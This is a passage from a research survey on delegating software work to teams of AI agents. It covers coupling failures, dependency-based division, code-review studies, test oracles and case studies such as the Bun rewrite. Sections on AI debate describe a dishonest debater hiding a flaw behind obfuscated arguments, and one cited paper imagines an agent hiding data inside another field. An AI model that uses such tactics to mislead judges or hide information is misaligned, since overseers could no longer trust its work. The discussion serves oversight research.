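In 14 of the 15 coupling breaks in team runs, the agent tested the program after the edit but missed the problem because none of its tests used an input that the edited code rejected. On solar, for example, the main agent added a check that rejected any string followed by a line break. Every line that imports another file contains such a string. The agent then ran 27 tests, all on programs one line long. Lyu and colleagues later gave the broken code to four new sessions. All four wrote their own longer inputs, ran into the fault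 within 38 minutes, and fixed it.

The clearest failure caused by dividing the work was in an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The main agent kept the core and assigned each of the nine standard libraries to a different subagent. This worked for the libraries that the core only calls. But the debug and coroutine libraries also have to call back into the core to use its record of which functions are running. The main agent didn't provide a way to do this, and no subagent had the job of adding one.

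The single agent passed 76 tests that the team failed, and 69 of them depended on this missing interface. It finished at 94.5%, compared with 90.1% for the team. Each setup was run only once, and the single agent had four hours while the team had two, but more time would have helped the team only if an agent had noticed that the interface was missing. The jet engine project had a similar problem. Each component was assigned to a team, but no one attended to important interfaces between the major systems.

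### How newer models changed the result

The average gain from subagents on the sixteen hard tasks fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Lyu and colleagues attribute the drop to better single agents. A single GPT-6.1 Sol agent worked for 67 minutes on average before stopping, compared with 32 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the long runs, the median number of files a single agent wrote rose from 1 to 21.

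However, the results don't show a steady decline. Ten of the sixteen tasks came from the random sample, and on those the median gain rose from 2.0 to 8.4 points. The average fell mainly because of the other six, where the gain dropped from about 15 points to about 3. One bad result, on the networking library quinn, also lowered the average. A subagent added a module that made every client call wait 30 seconds, and the team scored 28 points less than a single agent.

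Newer models also began to divide the programming itself. On four of the hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's subagents wrote none of the final code, while GPT-6.1 Sol's wrote between 42% and 72% of it. The newer results are therefore better evidence about dividing coupled work, and they are fairly encouraging. GPT-6.1 Sol's team beat the single agent on eight of the ten hard tasks in the random sample.

A smaller replication with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 produced similar results. On ten random ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised its average score from 90.7% to 95.5% at about three times the cost. In long runs on solar, its team finished 10 points ahead of its single agent, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's team finished 20 points behind. If coupling in the compiler caused GPT-5.6 Sol's team to fall behind, a different model could still overcome that coupling.

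These results come from one to three runs per set-up, and the long runs covered three tasks that the researchers selected. The agents started from scratch and could choose their own architecture, so the study tests whether agents can divide new work. It can't show whether an existing modular structure makes a program easier to delegate.

### Dividing a program along its dependencies

Lyu and colleagues let the main agent decide what to give its subagents. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, calculate the division from a graph of the program's dependencies. A possible division *P* assigns each file to an agent, and its total cost is:

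*T*(*P*) = *W*(*P*) + *α* × *C*(*P*)

*W* is the time taken by the longest sequence of files that must be worked on one after another. *C* is the total strength of the dependencies between different agents' work, and *α* is the weight given to *C*. Using more agents can shorten *W*, but it usually increases *C*.

For example, suppose a shop's program has four files that take 10 minutes each. The invoice page depends strongly on the price rules (strength 6) and weakly on the customer accounts (strength 1). The login page depends strongly on the customer accounts (strength 6). If *α* is 1, the possible divisions include:

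| Division | Longest sequence (*W*) | Crossing dependencies (*C*) | Total (*T*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent writes everything | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Each file has its own agent | 20 | 13 | 33 |
| One agent writes prices and invoices, another accounts and login | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| One agent writes prices and accounts, another invoices and login | 30 | 13 | 43 |

Two agents cost about half as much as one if strongly linked files stay with the same agent, but they cost more than a single agent if those files are split between the two.

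Yang and colleagues' system, Co-Coder, first has a language model plan the program's files and their imports. Co-Coder then estimates the strength of each dependency from the names that two files share. It sets aside the hubs, files with unusually many links. Each hub that many files depend on gets its own agent, while the hubs that depend on many files all go to one agent. A clustering algorithm groups the remaining files, and each agent starts a file as soon as the files it depends on are ready.

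They compared Co-Coder with three alternatives on 10 small Python projects from the DevEval benchmark and 18 larger ones from CodeProjectEval. Every agent used GPT-5 mini, a small model.

| Set-up | Tests passed, small projects | Tests passed, larger projects | Average cost, larger projects | Average time, larger projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 56.8% | 20.1% | $1.03 | 46 minutes |
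| One agent per file | 57.7% | 23.3% | $1.65 | 30 minutes |
| Claude Code with agent teams | 54.1% | 16.3% | $0.38 | 11 minutes |
| Co-Coder | 68.1% | 34.1% | $0.67 | 22 minutes |

Agents that each wrote one file often produced parts that didn't fit together, and had to redo them. Co-Coder, which divides a project among agents where it finds useful boundaries, passed more tests than a single agent at a lower cost. Its advantage tended to be larger in projects with more dependencies per file (a correlation of 0.65 across 16 projects), so good division may help tightly coupled programs most. A project with many dependencies per file can still be divided if its files form separate clusters. When almost every file depends on almost every other, Co-Coder finds no useful boundary and gives all the work to one agent.

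Dividing the work is only one possible reason for Co-Coder's advantage over a single agent. Its agents also benefit from shorter conversations, and it sends each failed test back to the agent responsible for the file. A stronger model might need less help, as Lyu and colleagues' single agents did on some tasks.

Mohammadi and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues' paper and another 2026 paper, by Pan and Luo, as reporting the same pattern as their own trials. *DepWareTrans* (2026), a study of translating programs from one language to another, also reports that translating dependent components in batches works better than translating file by file, though large central components remained difficult even with batching. Such hubs are a problem for any division of the work because they have strong links to several groups. The code that every input passes through in Lyu and colleagues' coupling breaks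 is also a hub.

### Does Conway's law hold for agents?

The Lua interpreter fits Conway's idea that a system's structure matches the way its designers communicate. The program had a module for nearly every assignment but lacked the one connection that no agent was assigned to make.

The file counts offer weaker support. On 20 ProgramBench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's median program had one file with or without subagents, which is expected if the subagents only explored. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the median was seven files for a team and three for a single agent. But Opus 5.5 wrote 13 to 25 files when working alone, so the choice of model affected how finely the code was divided at least as much as using several agents instead of one.

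Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, treats the agents as the organisation and their shared specification as its communication. In 51 tasks, two agents wrote alternate functions of the same class without exchanging messages. With a full specification, their combined code passed 58% of the tests, compared with 89% for a single agent. When the specification gave only the functions' names and inputs, the pair passed 25% and the single agent 56%. The fuller specification helped both set-ups, but the single agent stayed about 30 points ahead.

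Chacón Sartori designed the experiment to provoke conflicts. He told one agent to store data as lists and the other to use dictionaries, which look items up by name, and he hid from both agents the code that sets up the shared data. The functions of a class also normally belong together, so splitting them between agents is close to the worst way to divide a program. The experiment shows that agents need shared decisions when their parts are tightly coupled. It doesn't test whether a program's structure comes to resemble the agents' organisation, because Chacón Sartori fixed the division in advance.

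Many agent systems are now designed so that the organisation of the agents resembles the structure of the code. In Geng and Neubig's *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026), a manager agent maps the dependencies before it assigns any work. *AECP* (2026) describes a system that forwards one agent's findings to the agents whose modules depend on that agent's module. Both follow Thompson's advice to fit the organisation to the tasks. A match between agents and code in such a system is not evidence for Conway's law, because the designers created it deliberately.

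*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* proposes a test that could provide such evidence. Researchers would map which people talk to each other, which agents delegate to each other or depend on the same context, and which modules depend on each other or change together. They would then check whether delegation and shared context help predict problems such as rework, defects and conflicts when parts are combined, after accounting for communication between people. Nobody has reported results from this test.

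*Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* questions whether agents should be organised this way at all. It argues that messages between agents lose information, and that hiding information behind interfaces helps people, whose working memory is limited, but deprives agents of facts they need. It recommends that agents coordinate through a shared repository that is open to all of them and warns them when many other parts depend on the code they are about to change.

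The paper supports this with imagined examples. In one, an interface doesn't let an agent pass on a food item's expiry date, so the agent hides the date in the last decimal places of the item's weight. Another agent later rounds the weight and destroys the date. Agents could plausibly create latent dependencies this way, but the paper doesn't show that they do. The paper also accepts that modules help control dependencies and make verification possible, so removing the boundaries between modules could make both harder.

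Lyu and colleagues' results don't clearly favour either approach. Their subagents already shared one workspace and could read each other's files, but this didn't make any agent responsible for the interface that the Lua team left out. However, most coupling breaks in team runs had nothing to do with subagents' code, so a map of who delegated to whom probably wouldn't have predicted them. A map of which code every input passes through would have been more useful.

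## Is work easier to check when it is divided into parts?

A small part of a program is easier to understand than the whole, so dividing the work should help people or other agents find faults inside each part. But checking the parts separately can miss faults in how they fit together. For instance, checking each agent's work against its assignment would not have revealed the interface missing from the Lua interpreter.

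### Combining separate checks

Computer scientists use assume-guarantee reasoning to work out when it is enough to check each part separately. For each part, the checker writes down an assumption (what the part needs from its surroundings) and a guarantee (what the part will do if the assumption holds). The checker then tests or proves each guarantee on its own.

Suppose an online shop has a currency module that converts prices and an invoice module that adds them up. The currency module guarantees that every amount it produces is a whole number of cents, and this doesn't depend on the invoice module. The invoice module guarantees a correct total if every amount it receives is a whole number of cents. Someone who has checked both guarantees can conclude that the modules will add up the converted prices correctly, without running them together. This can save a lot of work. If each module can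 be in 1,000 states, the pair can be in up to a million, but the separate checks need to cover only 2,000.

The conclusion holds only if the currency module's guarantee covers everything the invoice module assumes. If someone confirmed the guarantee for purchases but not for refunds, a refund could produce a wrong total. The modules also must not affect each other in ways the written assumptions omit. If both store intermediate results in the same temporary file, one could overwrite the other's data even though each passed its own check. A tightly coupled part has more assumptions to write down, and the list will omit any latent dependencies.

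The reasoning can also go wrong when assumptions are circular. Suppose the payment module charges the customer only after the warehouse module reserves the item, and the warehouse module reserves the item only after the payment module charges the customer. Each module works when a tester supplies the missing signal by hand. When the modules run together, each waits for the other and the order never goes through.

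An argument that two modules are correct can be sound even if it is circular, with each module relying on the other. Suppose two modules take turns updating an account, and each keeps the balance at zero or above as long as it was at zero or above when the module received it. If the account starts at zero, neither module can be the first to make the balance negative, so it never becomes negative. This kind of argument can show that something bad never happens, but not that something good eventually happens, because two modules that wait forever never break a rule.

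### How links add risk

A simple calculation shows why the connections matter so much. Suppose a system has ten modules, and each has a 1% chance of still containing a fault after someone has checked it. Suppose each link between two modules also has a 2% chance of a fault that checks of the modules can't detect. These numbers are only illustrative. If all the faults are independent and the system has *L* links, the chance that the whole system is sound is:

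0.99¹⁰ × 0.98ᴸ

Connecting ten modules takes at least nine links. If every module has a link to every other, there are 45.

| Links | Chance that all modules are sound | Chance that all links are sound | Chance that the whole is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 45 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The module checks are equally good in every row, but the chance that the whole system works falls by more than half as the number of links rises from nine to 45. With 45 links, perfect module checks would raise that chance only from 0.36 to 0.40, while halving the risk at each link would raise it to 0.58.

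Dividing the work more finely can make things worse. Suppose someone splits each of the ten modules in two, making twenty modules with a 0.5% chance of a fault each. They need at least 19 links, and the chance that the whole is sound falls from 0.75 to 0.62. Even if the twenty modules had no faults, the chance would be only 0.68. With these numbers, finer division helps only if it also makes the links safer.

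The independence assumption is often wrong. If one agent writes all ten modules and misreads the same requirement each time, the faults will occur together. For the same individual fault rates, this clustering makes a system more likely to have no faults, but a system that does have faults will tend to have many. The calculation also assumes that a module's fault rate doesn't depend on how many links it has. This probably understates the faults in the tightly coupled system, since a module with nine neighbours is harder to check than a module with one or two.

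### Dividing a task until each part has a check

In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues proposed contract-first decomposition, which divides work so that the results can be checked. Under this method, a person or agent may delegate a task only if there is a precise way to verify the result, and should divide the task further if the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify.

A manager who cannot easily check a finished market report could divide the job into collecting sales figures, calculating growth rates and drafting a summary. A second person can then compare the figures with the original records, and a program can repeat the calculations. The summary is harder to check, even paragraph by paragraph, because it may give a misleading overall impression when every sentence is accurate.

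Besides tests, the proposal includes review by an outside auditor or a panel when the person delegating lacks the expertise to judge a result, and cryptographic methods that can sometimes prove an agent ran a calculation correctly without revealing private data. Tomašev and colleagues also consider cases where an agent passes part of its task to a second agent. The person may be unable to inspect the second agent's work, so the first agent checks it and sends back a signed report. The person then relies on the first agent's ability to check, and if that agent misses a fault, it will sign a report approving the faulty work.

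Tomašev and colleagues base their framework largely on lessons from human organisations, and they propose contract-first decomposition as a design principle without testing it experimentally. Some indirect evidence supports part of the principle, because people repair difficult programs better after someone has divided the programs well. But Mazeika and colleagues tried to assess freelance projects with scoring lists, which divide a judgement into precise checks. The lists did not work, which is evidence against applying the principle everywhere.

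Under the rule, somebody still has to confirm that the whole task will meet its purpose if every part passes its check. In the currency example, this took one short argument about cents. For a report or a product design, it may be as hard as judging the finished work. Contracts and checks also take time, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that for short, predictable, low-stakes tasks, this overhead can exceed the value of the task.

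### Can people judge a hard answer one step at a time?

AI safety researchers have studied a more ambitious version of this idea because they want people to be able to supervise AI models on questions too hard for any person to judge directly. The research organisation Ought used the term factored cognition for solving a problem by dividing it into small questions that different people can answer without knowing about the rest. If this works for answering questions, it might also work for checking answers. For example, a person who can't evaluate a summary of a whole book might be able to check a summary of each chapter against the chapter, and then the final summary against the chapter summaries.

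In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models argue about an answer and a person judges the debate without having to check every part. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The model looking for flaws claims that one function returns the wrong value. The model that wrote the code traces the function step by step, and the two disagree about what a library does. They eventually narrow the disagreement to which version of the library the company is running, which the judge can look up without reading the rest of the code.

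*Artificial Organisations* summarises a small experiment by Irving and his co-authors that shows why dividing work into parts could make it easier to check. An image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified 59.4% of digits correctly, and 88.9% when two competing models chose the pixels. A checker that sees only a small part of the work can do much better if someone who sees all of it has a reason to point out the important part.

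### Obfuscated arguments

This approach assumes that an honest debater can find any flaw in an argument. In the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020, a dishonest debater can divide an argument so that everyone knows it contains an error but nobody can locate it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime by dividing the possible factors into ten ranges and saying that none contains a factor. If the honest debater challenges one range, the dishonest debater divides it into ten smaller ranges and makes the same claim about each.

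Both debaters know that at least one of the ten claims must be false, but to prove it, the honest debater would have to find a factor. If only one of the ten claims is false in each round, an honest debater who picks ranges at random has a one in a million chance of following the error through six rounds.

This example is a problem for the idea that dividing work makes it checkable. The division is very clean by most standards. Each claim is precise, and it is obvious how the claims combine, because the number is prime if and only if all of them are true. But the division replaces one question, which a fast test can answer, with ten that are too hard to answer. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments also emerged naturally in Barnes's experiments, so they may be a practical problem as well as a theoretical one.

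### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't need to locate the error. The prover, Alice, divides a claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then chooses one subclaim to divide in the next round, and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. In the last round, a person judges the claim that remains.

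Alice earns points for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's error, and more points if the error is large. Before the last round, the rules measure this error by comparing the probability Bob gave a claim with the probability implied by his estimates for its subclaims. An honest Alice can therefore exploit inconsistencies in Bob's answers.

In the prime number example, suppose exactly one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. Bob can say that each is 90% likely to be true and still be certain that one is false. Alice will probably choose a true subclaim, for which Bob's estimate is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. She gains very little by hiding the flaw, even though Bob never finds it.

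Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can divide the problem suitably. This result assumes that she can answer every question her division might raise and that her argument is stable. They also prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is obfuscated, without needing much more computing power than she has.

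An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims cause only a small doubt about its conclusion. Let *ε* be the largest chance that any one subclaim has the wrong answer. The argument is *ρ*-stable if:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug show it works, when two thirds of them do. One sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to switch sides to overturn the majority. This gives *ρ* = 4 regardless of the number of studies.

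By contrast, suppose a conclusion depends on ten steps that must all be right. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%, so *ρ* = 10. With 100 steps, *ρ* would be 100. Each additional round multiplies the number of debates needed to train the models by roughly *ρ*. Ignoring constants, three rounds would require 64 debates if *ρ* is 4, and 1,000 if *ρ* is 10. Choosing subclaims at random would also take 1,000 debates if each round had ten subclaims, so the new rules offer little advantage in this case.

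Prover-estimator debate should therefore work best when many partly independent pieces of evidence support a conclusion, and worst when a single error is fatal, as in many programs, where one faulty module can stop the whole system. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice could then provide many overlapping tests, which together make a strong case even if Bob doubts each one. For mathematical claims, they suggest requiring machine-checked proofs.

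This research is theoretical, and the paper includes no experiments that train a model with these rules. The results are about average performance, so a particular debate can still end in the wrong verdict. The computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, which limits each division to a few parts. The person also has to judge the last round correctly, and a mistake that people make consistently would mislead the models. The main theorem was itself hard to check. The first version had an error in the definition of stability, which three of the paper's authors found and fixed in a revision dated July 2026.

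### Does splitting a change help reviewers?

Experiments with programmers test more directly whether dividing work helps a checker. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, Di Biase and colleagues (2019) asked 28 professional developers and students to review two changes to a simple arcade game. One change gave an enemy a new behaviour, and the other reorganised existing code. Half the reviewers received both changes in a single pull request (a proposed change that somebody reviews before it becomes part of the program), and the other half received them as two separate pull requests. The researchers had deliberately put three faults in the code.

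| Outcome | One combined change | Two separate changes | Detectable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found, all reviewers | 20 | 17 | No |
| False alarms, all reviewers | 6 | 1 | Yes |
| Suggested improvements, all reviewers | 7 | 19 | No |
| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes | No |

Splitting the changes reduced false alarms but didn't help reviewers find more faults, work faster or understand the purpose of the changes better. However, reviewers of the split changes agreed more strongly that the code had a logical structure. Reviewers may therefore think better of a change that looks well organised without finding more of its faults.

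With 14 reviewers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The result for false alarms is also fragile, because it depends on only seven comments and the researchers tested many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. The whole change was about 100 lines in a program of about 3,000, so reviewers may not have needed much help. Di Biase and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Tao and Kim, students did review tasks better, and in about the same time, when the changes were already separated.

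The two changes also had different purposes, so they were natural to separate. Splitting one tightly coupled change in two would be a harder test, because a reviewer might need to see both halves to judge either.

### Does dividing a program help people repair it?

*Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found much larger benefits. The researchers chose 30 difficult competition problems that GPT-4's programs had failed to solve. Eleven expert programmers and 19 less experienced ones tried to repair these programs, working sometimes from the original and sometimes from a version that a model had divided into functions, each with a description. The researchers compared the outputs of the two versions to check that the division had not changed what the program did.

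Experts fully repaired 56.7% of the programs in their original form and 90% in the divided versions. Less experienced programmers improved from 30% to 63.3%, slightly better than the experts did with the original programs. The less experienced programmers also took 12 minutes instead of 40 to get their programs to pass an average of 68% of the tests.

How the model divided the program mattered. Wen and colleagues guided the model with their records of how quickly people had repaired different versions of the same program and what those people said had helped. The resulting divisions worked better than those from an unguided model, and better than those from a mechanical rule that turned every loop and condition into a separate function. The best divisions isolated special cases, such as an empty pile in a puzzle about piles of stones, and made the overall logic clear.

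People were bad at recognising which division would help. When shown two versions but not asked to repair either, they picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. A standard measure of code complexity did about as badly, at 48.4%. GPT-4 was right 78.1% of the time when it had examples of people's experiences. A manager who divides work in the way that looks clearest may therefore not make it easier to check.

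Large differences between the tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with di Biase and colleagues' null result. Wen and colleagues found that division made little difference on problems that took less experienced programmers under 25 minutes, but helped a lot on those that took them over 40. The reviews in di Biase and colleagues' experiment took about 13 minutes. Wen and colleagues also divided the program itself, while di Biase and colleagues divided only the changes to it.

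Wen and colleagues' experiment also measures repair more than detection. Participants debugged programs that were all faulty, so nobody had to decide whether to trust a program that looked correct. The researchers didn't test the subtle errors that people tend to overlook, which are the most dangerous when a person accepts an agent's work. The programs were also short solutions to self-contained puzzles, with no links to a larger system.

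Dividing the work helped AI checkers too. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether its own programs were correct rose from 10.2% to 42.9% on one set of problems, which was still worse than random guessing, and from 26.7% to 62.5% on another. The mechanical rule also made GPT-4 a better judge, but on the first set GPT-4 repaired slightly fewer programs with the rule than without it. Today's models are far more capable, so these figures are evidence that division can help a weak checker, but little evidence of how much it would help a current one.

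### Dividing the checking instead of the work

Another option is to leave the work whole and give each checker a different question. *Artificial Organisations* describes a system in which one AI agent writes a document, a second compares its claims with the sources, and a third judges the quality of the argument. The third agent can't open the sources, so it can't rely on them to make sense of a badly explained argument.

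In 474 tasks, the agent that compared claims with sources classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as containing fabricated material. The system's quality scores rose by 79% on average between the first draft and the accepted version. But the system produced both figures, and it also wrote the text of the paper under human direction. The study didn't compare the separate checkers with a single checker that did both jobs. The design might work well, but these results don't establish that separating the checkers caused the improvement.

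Dividing the checking between agents also leaves a gap similar to the one between modules. An argument may be persuasive only because it leaves out a source that contradicts it. The agent that reads the sources may find every claim accurate, and the agent that judges the argument can't detect the omission because it hasn't read the sources.

### How reviewers handle agents' changes

Coding agents now submit so many pull requests that researchers can study how people review them. This lets researchers test whether reviewers handle small, contained changes more easily than large ones that affect many parts of a program.

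Several studies found that larger changes fare worse in code review. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that larger changes by agents increase the burden on reviewers. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarises two other 2026 studies. Ehsani and colleagues found that projects accept agents' larger changes less often, and Destefanis and colleagues found the same for every agent they examined. Changes by human authors also seem harder to review well when they affect more files. In a 2015 study that Farrag also cites, Bosu and colleagues found that a smaller share of reviewers' comments on such changes were useful.

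Reviewers' own accounts fit this pattern. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), they say they can review AI-written changes that have a clear purpose, a limited scope and concrete evidence that the code works. They also want a person who will answer questions and take responsibility. Limited scope is close to modularity, but the other conditions could apply equally to a large, tightly coupled change.

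*AgenticFlict* (2026) reports that agents' larger changes are also more likely to cause merge conflicts, which occur when two people or agents edit the same lines in incompatible ways. The software that combines changes detects these conflicts automatically, so they are among the easiest faults to find in how parts fit together. Edits in different files can be just as incompatible without causing a merge conflict.

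None of this shows that reviewers miss more faults in large changes. A project may reject a large change because it is worse, because it does something nobody wanted, or because no one has time to read it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that acceptance was most strongly associated with the submitter's characteristics. If experienced contributors also submit smaller changes, some of the apparent effect of size may come from their experience.

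Acceptance is also a poor measure of checking. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that most AI-generated pull requests receive no review. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects accepted 28.3% of 33,707 agent pull requests instantly. A small change might be accepted quickly because it is easy to check or because nobody thought it needed checking. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects accept agents' changes faster than people's on average. It suggests that this may be because narrower tasks need less coordination, but doesn't test this explanation.

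People may also be paying less attention to code review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 repositories of AI-related code and found that people were writing fewer review comments per thousand changed lines. The rate fell for changes with and without detected AI use, so AI authorship can't fully explain the decline. Fewer comments could also mean that the code had improved.

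So far, there is no clear sign that hurried reviews are letting more faults through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined what people at one company submitted after it accepted their changes. Controlling for the size of the change, people whose change was AI-written were 5.3 percentage points more likely than others to submit a bug fix within a week. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs. The study could not establish whether a fix concerned the same files as the earlier change, and it would have missed any fault that took more than two weeks to appear.

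### What reviewers need to know about the rest of the program

Even a small change can be hard to check if the reviewer has to know a lot about the code outside it. Farrag measured how often this knowledge appears in reviews. In one example, an agent edited documentation about evaluating data, and the reviewer pointed out that people more commonly used another function, which was in a file the agent hadn't changed. The edited text may have been accurate, but nobody could have found this problem by reading it alone.

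Farrag examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories. A program compared the names in each comment with the existing code and found that 6.5% of the comments mentioned something outside the change. In a validation sample of comments on agents' changes, about 82% of the references the program reported were correct, but it found only about 59% of those that existed. These figures suggest that the real share is higher, at roughly 9%.

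Comments that mentioned outside code were more common in larger repositories. In a repository with ten times as many code files, the odds that a comment mentioned outside code were 1.35 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 1.59), which would raise a share of 6.5% to about 8.6%. Most of the increase was between small repositories and those with a few thousand files. When Farrag used a simpler model and corrected for the program's errors, the estimate fell to 1.22 and the interval widened to 0.88 to 1.69, a range that includes no effect.

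Comments on pull requests by human authors followed a similar pattern. Farrag had expected comments to increase more steeply with size for agents, because an agent sees only part of a large repository. In his main comparison, the increase was slightly steeper for agents, but the difference disappeared when he compared pull requests from the same repository in the same month. Having a file of instructions for the agent also made no clear difference to how comments varied with size.

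Farrag did not measure coupling, and a large repository has more existing functions for a reviewer to mention even if its modules are almost independent. His results do show that reviewers sometimes check a part using knowledge from outside it. They can't show how often reviewers approved a change without that knowledge, because a missed problem leaves no comment to count.

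## Can tightly coupled work be delegated if the whole result can be tested?

A reviewer needs to know how a change fits into a program mainly because it's hard to tell whether everything still works just by running the program. If an oracle could settle that question, it might not matter how, or even whether, anyone had divided the work. The most serious rival to the modularity claim is therefore that agents do well wherever a good oracle exists, and that modular work only looks easier to delegate because people tend to test it better.

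### What oracles can miss

A test suite is a set of inputs and the behaviour a correct program should show for each. It detects only faults that affect those inputs, and the expected behaviour may be wrong. A reference program is more flexible because it gives an answer for any input someone tries. But if the reference has a bug, the new program has to copy the bug to match it.

A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. A proof about software can cover every possible input at once, which testing can't do. But the checker doesn't check whether the proved statement is the one people cared about.

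These gaps matter more when the work is difficult. Suppose an agent keeps making independent attempts at a job until one passes the oracle. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct and *m* the chance that the oracle passes an incorrect one. If the oracle always passes correct work, then:

chance that the accepted result is wrong = (1 − *p*) × *m* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *m*)

| Chance that an attempt is correct | Accepted result is wrong, if the oracle passes 1 in 100 bad attempts | Accepted result is wrong, if the oracle passes 1 in 10,000 |
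|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 9% |

A test suite that is good enough for an easy job can be nearly useless for a very hard one. If coupling makes each attempt less likely to succeed, coupled work needs better tests to be as safe to delegate. Real attempts also aren't independent, because an agent that can see which tests fail will fix those faults first. The remaining faults are then increasingly ones the tests can't detect.

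### Moving Bun to another language

Bun is a tool for running and packaging programs written in JavaScript and TypeScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, moved its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner now works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

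The old program was tightly coupled. All the Zig code formed a single compilation unit, so its files could depend on each other in loops. Sumner wanted to divide the Rust version into about 100 units that compile separately, with no loops between them. He calls circular dependencies the trickiest class of error. Agents worked out where to move the code that caused them and moved it, which exposed about 16,000 more compiler errors for the agents to fix.

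Bun also had an unusually good test suite. The tests were written in TypeScript and examined the program from outside, so they worked on the Rust version too. On one version of Linux, the suite made nearly 1.4 million checks in about 60,000 tests. Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed on all six platforms, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) also credits these tests with making the rewrite possible. He describes them as a conformance suite, a set of tests that any version of a program must pass.

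But the agents had the old code to work from as well as the tests. Sumner asked them to translate each of the 1,448 Zig files into a matching Rust file and to keep the old architecture. This made the translation more modular than the program itself. Two files can depend heavily on each other and still be easy to translate separately, because the old code already settles most of the decisions that the translators would otherwise have to agree on.

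Zig and Rust handle memory differently, so the old code left some decisions about the translation open. Before the translation began, Sumner and Claude wrote a guide to converting common patterns, and agents compiled a table of how long each piece of stored data should last. Sumner first tried the process on three files. Two agents then reviewed each translated file, and the Rust compiler rejected many kinds of memory error that Zig would have allowed.

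Despite all this, the rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, or faults the old version didn't have. Sumner's team has fixed them all. In one case, a line that checked for an error also added a file to the list Bun uses to update a web page during development. Zig runs such checks in every version of a program, but the Rust equivalent doesn't run in the released version. As a result, the feature worked in the developers' build but failed for some users.

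In another case, an agent left a placeholder that reduced the number of filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects reached the new limit and triggered an old counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. At least one test also raised a false alarm. It required Bun to report an error when reading a file with 25,000 nested levels, but the Rust version used less memory and read the file successfully.

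Nineteen regressions is few for a change of about a million lines, although the count includes only faults found by July. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Sumner estimates that the work cost about $165,000 at public prices and would have taken three engineers who knew the code a year. The Bun rewrite is good evidence that agents can take over work on a tightly coupled program, and it refutes the idea that modularity determines what people can delegate. It doesn't show that an oracle alone is enough, because the old program also supplied a detailed design.

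### A compiler with no old code to translate

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C from scratch. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of Rust that could build Linux for three types of processor. The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini used.

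Carlini specified some features of the design but didn't assign the parts to agents. Each agent chose its next task and claimed it by leaving a file in a shared folder. The agents could split much of the work by each taking a different failing test from existing compiler test suites. Carlini says that he spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback, and that an agent will solve the wrong problem if the check is not nearly perfect.

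This arrangement stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. They could test the whole result, since the kernel either worked or didn't, but a failure gave them little idea where to look.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. He had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If the kernel then worked, the fault wasn't in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it failed, an agent could give more of those files to GCC to narrow down the cause. This let agents fix different bugs in different files, and the new compiler eventually handled every file.

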